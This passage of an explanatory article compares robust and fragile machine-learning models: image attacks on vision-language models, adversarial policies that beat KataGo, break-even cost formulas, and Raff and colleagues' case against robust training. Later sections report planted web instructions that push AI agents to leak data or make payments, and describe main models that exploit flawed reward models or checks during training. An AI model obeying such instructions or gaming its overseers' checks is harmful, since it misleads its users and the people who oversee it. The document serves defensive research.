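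The test used 200 pictures, each in an unaltered version and one altered by up to 16/255. The attacks had again been computed against other models. Three of the models tested are versions of LLaVA: the fragile original, one with the image network from FARE, and one trained against attacks throughout, called Delta2. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the model answered immediately and when it reasoned before answering.

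| Model | Unaltered pictures | Attacked pictures |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA (fragile) | 69.5 → 82.0 | 38.0 → 44.5 |
| LLaVA with FARE | 61.5 → 71.0 | 56.0 → 65.5 |
| Delta2 | 62.0 → 72.5 | 62.0 → 73.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | 57.0 → 67.5 | 13.0 → 18.0 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 63.5 → 68.5 | 27.0 → 27.5 |

The two large models chose from 1,000 possible answers and the others from 30, so the two groups aren't comparable. Within each group, reasoning helped every model on unaltered pictures. On attacked pictures, only the two robust models had statistically significant gains.

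Reasoning didn't narrow the accuracy gap. On unaltered pictures, Delta2 was 7.5 points behind the fragile LLaVA when both answered without reasoning, and 9.5 points behind when both reasoned. The two-point increase amounts to only four pictures, so it may be chance. Delta2 with reasoning was more accurate than the fragile model without it, 72.5% against 69.5%. Extra computation can therefore make up for a robust model's lost accuracy, but it would improve a fragile model at least as much.

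McDonald and colleagues also gave the attacker access to the models' weights and counted the steps an attack needed to succeed. They repeated the protective rule in the prompt as a crude way to add computation. Against a very large attack budget of 64/255, five repetitions raised the average from 25 steps to 63 for Delta2, but only from 6.2 to 7.4 for the fragile LLaVA. At 16/255, LLaVA with FARE went from 19 steps to 27. More steps make an attack more work, but it can still succeed, so these figures can't be converted into robust accuracy.

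InternVL 3.5, a model trained to reason at length, showed the same pattern. Thousands of words of reasoning about each picture made it significantly more robust only after McDonald and colleagues had fine-tuned its image network against attacks. At least for pictures, extra computation at answer time therefore supplements robust training but doesn't replace it. The researchers acknowledge that such training can lower accuracy on ordinary inputs and suggest it mainly for security applications. Longer reasoning may also create risks when an attacker can read it or when the model acts autonomously.

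### Filters and restricted agents

A developer can also leave the language model unchanged and add two classifiers, one to check requests and the other to check answers. This preserves the model's abilities, but users get no answer when a classifier wrongly blocks a harmless request. If one request in 10,000 is harmful and the classifiers wrongly block 0.5% of the rest, they block about 50 harmless requests for each harmful one that arrives. The classifiers also add computation. One with a tenth as many weights as the language model adds roughly a tenth to the computation needed to read each request.

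Filters are classifiers that an attacker can try to fool, so the results from Howe and colleagues are directly relevant to them. A fragile filter gives a fragile model little protection against someone who attacks both, just as a detector failed to protect a fragile image classifier.

Agents also read web pages and emails that may contain an attacker's instructions. One solution is to separate trusted instructions from untrusted data outside the model. The system makes its plan from the user's request alone, and whatever it reads later can fill in details, such as a date or an address, but can't add steps. This can give a security guarantee that doesn't depend on the model's judgement, provided the rules cover every action that matters. However, the agent can no longer complete some tasks. It can summarise an email, for example, but it can't safely carry out "do what this email asks", because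 the untrusted text would have to determine the plan.

### A superhuman Go program

The language models in these tests are far from perfect at their ordinary tasks, so greater ability might make them robust. The board game Go is a good test of this, because the best programs are far stronger than any human and learn by playing against an opponent that is trying to beat them. Strength and robustness also don't inherently conflict in Go, since a perfect player would win from every winning position against any opponent, however it played.

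*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports an attack on KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The researchers trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo, using less than 14% of the computation that went into training KataGo. The opponent won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, although even amateurs can beat it. It wins by reaching positions that KataGo misjudges badly, and human experts have copied this strategy to beat several superhuman programs.

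KataGo's form of answer-time computation is searching through possible continuations before each move. The amount of search is counted in "visits", and about 64 are enough for superhuman play. With ten million visits, KataGo still lost 72% of its games to this attacker. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* had given search as one reason to expect Go programs to be unusually hard to exploit, since unlimited search would find the best move.

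KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games (0.08% at first, later a few tenths of a percent) from positions typical of the attack. The program kept getting stronger, so any loss of ordinary strength was too small to distinguish from its general progress. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new attackers against the hardened networks. They also tried a more intensive defence of their own, in which an attacker and KataGo took turns learning to beat each other for nine rounds.

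| KataGo network | Attacker wins, 4,096 visits | Attacker wins, more search |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, not hardened | 97% | 72% (10 million visits) |
| December 2023, hardened by its developer | 65% | 27% (65,536 visits) |
| May 2024, hardened by its developer | 75% | 56% (65,536 visits) |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 42% (65,536 visits) |

Each row uses an attacker trained against that network or one close to it. Training the attackers that beat the hardened networks took 9% to 26% as much computation as training the networks themselves. Hardening made KataGo more difficult to beat, but it was still less robust than human players. Tseng and colleagues estimate that an amateur could defend against these attacks almost every time.

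The nine-round defence weakened the network. With 4,096 visits each, the hardened network lost 66% of its games to the 2022 network it started from, a difference of about 115 points on the Elo rating scale. The hardened network is almost certainly still superhuman, since it won a third of its games against a superhuman opponent.

Tseng and colleagues took about 90% of the training data from ordinary games. This share works much like β in TRADES. In preliminary experiments, shares of 80% or lower often made KataGo much weaker, while shares of 95% or higher slowed its progress against the attacker. They also switched off several features of KataGo's usual training and used only one set of rules, which may explain part of the lost strength.

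Accuracy and robustness don't conflict in Go, because perfect play achieves both, but the hardened network still became weaker. To the extent that adversarial training caused this, the loss came from limited training and a limited network, not from the task itself. Nobody knows whether accuracy and robustness conflict for photographs.

Changing the network's design didn't help. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program based on a vision transformer, and an attacker beat it in 78% of games even at 65,536 visits. For the same amount of search, the transformer program was also weaker in ordinary play than KataGo with its usual kind of network.

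### A smaller gap or weaker tests?

Most of the language models lost little or nothing on ordinary tasks, much less than image classifiers usually lose, but their tests are also easier to pass. The Go experiments show that testing against a fixed set of attacks can be misleading. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from two of the new attackers to its training. By May, one attacker's win rate had dropped from 65% to 3% and the other's from 91% to 0%. But a newly trained attacker beat the same network in 75% of games, so a test with only the first two would have wrongly suggested that KataGo had become robust without losing strength.

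Text classifiers have shown similar weaknesses. After adversarial training against one strong attack, they also resisted a weaker one. When Howe and colleagues moved the attacker's text to a different part of the input, the larger classifiers kept most of their protection, while the smaller ones kept less. In another position, the training did not reliably protect any classifier. Canale found that classifiers trained only against random text never reached the 10% target against the strong attack, whatever their size.

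More computation also currently favours the attacker. Howe and colleagues found that if attacker and defender both double their computation, the attack success rate rises at every model size they studied. The attacker's advantage shrinks as models grow, and they think sufficiently large models could eventually take more computation to attack than to defend. That would require the trend to continue well beyond the sizes they tested. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) likewise found that size alone doesn't consistently make chat models more robust, whereas more attack computation reliably raises the success rate.

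The small losses in ordinary performance are real, since testing with a stronger attack would not change a model's ordinary scores. How much protection the models gained remains uncertain. The small losses in text come from resisting particular attacks, while an image classifier with a robust accuracy of 70% at 8/255 has been tested against attacks that use its own weights to search the full range of allowed changes. Broader protection for language models will probably lower ordinary scores more. In Go, hardening caused no visible loss of strength when a few tenths of a percent of games were devoted to it. When Tseng and colleagues devoted 18% of games to it, the program became noticeably weaker, and a new attacker still won 59% of the time.

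## When is it worth replacing a fragile model with a robust one?

A robust model makes fewer errors than a fragile one on attacked inputs but more on ordinary ones, so the choice depends on how often attacks happen. Bunzel reports clean and robust accuracy separately because any single score would hide part of the trade-off. Choosing a model still requires combining them, and the natural weight for robust accuracy is the share of inputs that an attacker has altered.

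### The break-even point

Call that share p, and suppose that every error costs the same. On the ordinary inputs, a share 1 − p of the total, the robust model makes extra errors at a rate equal to the clean accuracy it loses. On the attacked inputs, it avoids errors at a rate equal to the robust accuracy it gains. It therefore makes fewer errors overall when

p > clean accuracy lost / (clean accuracy lost + robust accuracy gained)

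The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's ranking has 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy. The best fragile model has 99.5% clean accuracy, and I assume its robust accuracy is 0%, as is usual for undefended networks. Switching to the robust model loses 5.9 points of accuracy on clean inputs and gains 75.28 on attacked ones, so it reduces total errors only if more than about 7.3% of inputs are attacks (5.9 / (5.9 + 75.28)). If 100 of 10,000 inputs are attacks, the fragile model makes about 150 errors and the robust one about 658. If 1,000 are attacks, the fragile model makes 1,045 errors and the robust one 823.

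The table repeats the calculation for other pairs of models, again with 0% robust accuracy for the fragile one.

| Robust model | Fragile alternative | Lost | Gained | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, top of Bunzel's ranking | Best model, 99.5% | 5.9 | 75.28 | 7.3% |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformer from Wu's group | Best model, 99.5% | 3.74 | 74.97 | 4.8% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | WideResNet-28-10, 94.78% | 1.10 | 73.71 | 1.5% |
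| ImageNet, top of Bunzel's ranking | Best model, 91.0% | 12.2 | 62.12 | 16.4% |
| ImageNet, AdvXL | Best model, 91.0% | 7.1 | 71.0 | 9.1% |

The loss of clean accuracy matters much more here than the exact robust accuracy. A stronger attack lowered the first model's robust accuracy to 73.10%, but this raises its break-even share only to 7.5%. The low figure in the third row applies only to someone who can't use the best fragile model.

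The share p should include only attacks that the robust model can resist. If attackers rotate pictures or cover part of them with a sticker, training the model against changes of eight colour levels may help little or not at all.

### Unequal costs and repeated attempts

A successful attack often causes a larger loss than an ordinary error. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, give the example of a loan that a bank approves by mistake. An ordinary borrower may return the money, or a court may recover it, but a fraudster may already have moved the money to a country that won't cooperate, so the loss could be orders of magnitude larger.

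If an error under attack costs k times as much as an ordinary error, the robust accuracy gained counts k times:

p > clean accuracy lost / (clean accuracy lost + k · robust accuracy gained)

| Cost of an error under attack | Break-even, CIFAR-10 | Break-even, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth of an ordinary error | 43.9% | 66.3% |
| The same | 7.3% | 16.4% |
| 10 times as much | 0.78% | 1.9% |
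| 100 times as much | 0.08% | 0.20% |

At a cost ratio of 100, the robust CIFAR-10 model is worth having if just one input in about 1,300 is an attack.

The robust model offers less advantage when attackers can try repeatedly. Suppose an attacker can submit ten different pictures and needs only one to succeed. If each picture has an independent 24.7% chance of fooling the robust CIFAR-10 model, all ten fail only about 6% of the time. The fragile model is fooled on the first attempt, so switching to the robust model stops about 6% of these attackers, compared with 75% if each had a single attempt. If a successful attack is as harmful as an error on an ordinary input, and we count only whether each attacker eventually succeeds, there would have to be about one attacker for every ordinary input to justify the robust model. With a single attempt each, one attacker for every 13 ordinary inputs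 would be enough.

An attacker who has the model's weights can do even better by running the attack privately and submitting only a picture that works. If any picture will do, the robust model then offers almost no protection. If the attacker has to use a particular picture, such as a passport photo, more attempts may not help, though more computation might. Howe and colleagues measured the effect of more computation on attacks against spam classifiers. When the attack used a millionth of the model's pretraining computation on each message, a small amount of adversarial training cut the attack's success rate from 50% to under 10%, but the rate rose smoothly again as the attack used more computation.

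CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, expects persistent attackers to exploit the compromises defenders make between accuracy and robustness. Defenders can limit this by counting failed attempts. If a system locks an account after three failed attempts, about 43% of attackers never get past the robust CIFAR-10 model, while all of them get past the fragile one. Robustness is therefore worth more where attempts are limited or traceable.

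The savings from a robust model must also cover its extra training cost. Raff and colleagues estimate that robust training can easily take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training. Bartoldson's group counted only nine times as much per iteration, so any larger difference would have to come from bigger networks, more data or longer training. Suppose the extra cost is $100,000, every error costs $1, and 10% of inputs are attacks. The robust CIFAR-10 model avoids about 222 errors per 10,000 inputs, so it recovers the extra cost after about 4.5 million inputs, but it would never do so if only 5% of inputs were attacks.

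### The case for keeping the fragile model

Raff and colleagues argue that most real-world applications may have no immediate need for a robust model, because attacks are unlikely or other safeguards are cheaper. They use a simpler break-even formula. If the fragile model has accuracy A and the robust one loses z, the two are equally good when

z = A · p

If the fragile model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacked, the robust model needs an accuracy of at least 94.05%. The formula favors robust models because it assumes that attacks on them never succeed. Under that assumption, the break-even share of attacked inputs would be 5.9% for the CIFAR-10 pair and 13.4% for the ImageNet pair, compared with 7.3% and 16.4% using measured robust accuracy.

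For a fixed loss z, the net benefit of a robust model is A · p − z, which grows with the ordinary model's accuracy A, because an attack does more damage to a model that would otherwise have been right. Their conclusion that a robust model helps most when the ordinary model is least accurate therefore doesn't follow from this formula.

Their main argument is that p is usually small. Someone who knows everything about a company's model has probably broken into its systems already, and often has an easier way to do harm. For example, editing a patient's medical record is a simpler way to change the diagnosis than altering the scan so that a classifier misreads it. Attackers with less knowledge are more realistic, but they succeed less often. Raff and colleagues cite a study in which attacks based on imperfect knowledge of the target succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% with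 full knowledge.

This weakens the assumption that a fragile model has 0% accuracy under attack. If only a third of attacks succeed, the best fragile CIFAR-10 model gets about 67% of attacked pictures right. The robust model would get between 75.28%, its accuracy against a fully informed attacker, and 93.6%, its clean accuracy. The break-even share then rises from 7.3% to between 18% and 41%. However, many companies build on publicly available networks, which makes it easier for attackers to guess how their models work.

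Raff and colleagues also recommend safeguards that don't require a robust model. A company can require a credit card or a security key from users, which adds effort and risk for an attacker. It can check the model's answers against hand-written rules, or retrain the model every few months so that old attacks work less well. It can also have people label a random sample of inputs and compare their labels with the model's answers. If the model is wrong on 2% of the sample, successful attacks probably make up no more than about 2% of all inputs. If a successful attack costs the same as an ordinary error, that is too few to justify either of the top models in Bunzel's ranking. This kind of audit is much less useful when attacks are rare but very expensive. If an attack costs 1,000 times as much as an ordinary error, the break-even share of attacks on CIFAR-10 is about 0.008%, and ruling out that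 rate with 95% confidence would take roughly 38,000 labelled inputs with no attacks among them.

To support their view, Raff and colleagues examined eight supposedly real-world cases, mostly from a catalogue kept by the research organisation MITRE. In one, fraudsters used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a Chinese tax office's face recognition and obtained $77 million. Raff and colleagues would have required fingerprints, or registration in person and a cryptographic key. A robust model in the usual sense might not have helped, because a deepfake doesn't rely on a faint change to a picture. In another case, researchers got malicious files past Cylance, an antivirus product, by adding text that it associated with safe files. Cylance runs on customers' computers, where anyone can reverse-engineer it, and in this case Raff and colleagues consider robust training one of the few workable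 remedies.

Raff and colleagues recommend robust models mainly where a break-in has exposed the model or where a company ships the model to its users. They also make exceptions for governments, which face hostile states, for banks, where a successful attack pays well, and for companies whose models other businesses build into their own products. These organisations should first work out which models attackers are likely to target, then make the riskiest ones robust and change the surrounding procedures. Raff and colleagues expect the balance to shift as companies improve their ordinary security, because attacking the model will eventually become the easiest way in.

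The evidence for p is the weakest part of the case. Raff and colleagues rate the likelihood of each type of attack by their own judgement, and published cases can't show how many attacks nobody noticed or reported.

### Attacks on AI agents

Most of the newer evidence concerns language models that browse the web or use other tools. In indirect prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or document for an AI agent to read and follow. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) describes two searches for such instructions, by Google and the security company Forcepoint. Google searched an archive that collects 2 to 3 billion pages a month and found harmless pranks as well as instructions to leak data or delete files. Malicious instructions increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

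Google considered most of the traps unsophisticated but expects them to become more common and more advanced, according to Infobae's *Google escaneó la web buscando trampas para los agentes de IA* (2026). The archive leaves out sites that require a login, including social networks. Forcepoint found ten malicious or manipulative texts. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* reports that one contained a PayPal link, a fixed amount of $5,000 and full payment instructions. In July, Mascellino's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found sites that try to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

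These findings show that people now attack AI systems for money, but they don't give a value for p. Google and Forcepoint counted traps rather than agents that fell for them, and we can't work out how common the traps are from a 32% increase. Hidden instructions are also very different from faint changes to a photograph, so we can infer little from these findings about how often anyone attacks image classifiers.

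The harm from fooling a model varies greatly between applications. Forcepoint considers an agent that only summarises pages a low risk, and one that can send emails or make payments a high-impact target. A developer can therefore reduce the damage by limiting what the agent may do. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) describes a rule from Meta that agents working without human approval may have at most two of three capabilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. Raff and colleagues prefer this type of safeguard, since it works even if the model remains easy to fool.

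### Models that train or check other models

FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* argues that robustness matters even when nobody intends an attack. It points out that many plans for making advanced AI safe use helper models to train or check a main model. A common helper is a reward model, which learns from human ratings to score the main model's answers. The main model is then trained to get higher scores, so if the reward model scores some bad answers highly, training will tend to find them.

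Reward models for language already have this problem. Some give high scores to gibberish, so developers add a penalty that keeps the main model close to its original behaviour. Even a simple search can be enough. FAR.AI's Go-playing attacker started from random play and was winning decisively against the original KataGo after as little as 0.3% of KataGo's training time.

In the break-even formula, p could approach 100% in this setting, because every update pushes the main model towards whatever the helper scores highly. Raff and colleagues' main objection, that attacks are rare, therefore doesn't apply. But the problem of repeated attempts is most severe here, because training can make millions of them. A helper that withstands 75% of attacks still makes plenty of errors that training can exploit. Replacing a fragile helper with one of today's robust models might therefore only delay exploitation,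 and the robust model's lower clean accuracy would make its scores on ordinary outputs less reliable.

FAR.AI considers the risk highest when the helper provides the training signal. It is lower when the main model only imitates human examples, or when the helper only inspects the finished model. But even a final inspection can become a training signal, because a company is unlikely to abandon an expensive model after one failed test and will probably adjust the training and test again. Each round is another chance for the main model to pass because the test is flawed.

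### FAR.AI's research directions

FAR.AI proposes three lines of research. The first is to understand the problem better, mainly by measuring how robustness and ordinary capability change as models grow. The gap will widen if robustness improves more slowly than capability, and shrink if it improves faster. FAR.AI also wants to know whether chess programs and systems trained in other ways have the same weakness as Go programs.

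The result of this test can depend on the unit of measurement. Between the smallest and largest AdvXL networks compared under the same attack, robust accuracy rose by 15.7 points and clean accuracy by 10.3, so robustness improved faster in percentage points. It improved more slowly when measured by the share of errors removed, since errors fell by 33% on attacked pictures and by 38% on clean ones. A useful test would have to fix the unit in advance.

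The second line of research aims to improve the algorithms. FAR.AI supports this work but warns that many researchers are already doing it and that progress is uncertain. It sees more room for work on language models and game-playing systems, realistic attacks, and limited guarantees, such as that a model never makes a catastrophic mistake.

FAR.AI is most enthusiastic about the third, which it calls fault-tolerant alignment: designing the training process so that it still works when some of the models in it are easy to fool. It compares this to computer security, where administrators limit what each program can do as well as fixing its bugs. FAR.AI suggests several ways to do this:

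- Developers can prevent the main model from querying a helper that isn't needed for training, so it can't learn the helper's weaknesses by trial and error.
- They can use several helpers that work in different ways. An attack on one often fools another, so averaging their verdicts isn't safe, but a single helper that isn't fooled can still raise an alarm.
- They can limit how hard training pushes for a high score. One method starts with a model that imitates people, has it write several answers, and lets the helper choose the best. This gets expensive when the number of answers is large.
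- They can periodically return the main model to an earlier version and continue training with the updated helper. The helper then only has to avoid being fooled repeatedly by the same trick. If the new run turns out very differently from the old one, the old one may have exploited a flaw.

Even with these measures, the system needs at least one trustworthy component, as FAR.AI acknowledges, but a small component should be easier to secure than a whole system.

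FAR.AI also mentions "overshooting", which means building a more capable system than necessary and giving up the surplus to make it robust. This already works on CIFAR-10 if about 95% clean accuracy is enough, since the large vision transformer from Wu's group reaches 95.76%. It works less well in a competition, where a rival can put the same resources into a fragile system and keep the extra accuracy.

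### A forecast from 2023

In March 2023, FAR.AI estimated when researchers would solve adversarial robustness relative to the arrival of transformative AI (AI powerful enough to reshape the economy).

| Adversarial robustness is solved | FAR.AI's probability, March 2023 |
|---|---|
| Before transformative AI | 20% |
| After transformative AI | 45% |
| Never | 35% |

FAR.AI described these figures as subjective. It thought a solution was more likely to come after transformative AI because far more money would then depend on it, and AI could do some of the research. It cited cryptography as a precedent. Codebreakers kept up with codemakers for decades, and the Data Encryption Standard of 1975 was broken in 1999, but its successor, adopted in 2001, is still considered secure in practice. FAR.AI gave 35% to "never" because attacks might keep improving as fast as defences. Howe and colleagues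 later found that the attacker's advantage shrinks as models grow, which is consistent with either outcome.

The forecast sets a low bar by counting robustness as solved if nobody can practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. Attackers might still be able to trick a system into giving them 10% more in a trade, or divert most of its resources for a while, as long as the harm isn't permanent and the tricks eventually run out. So robustness could be solved in this sense while robust models remain several points less accurate than fragile ones.
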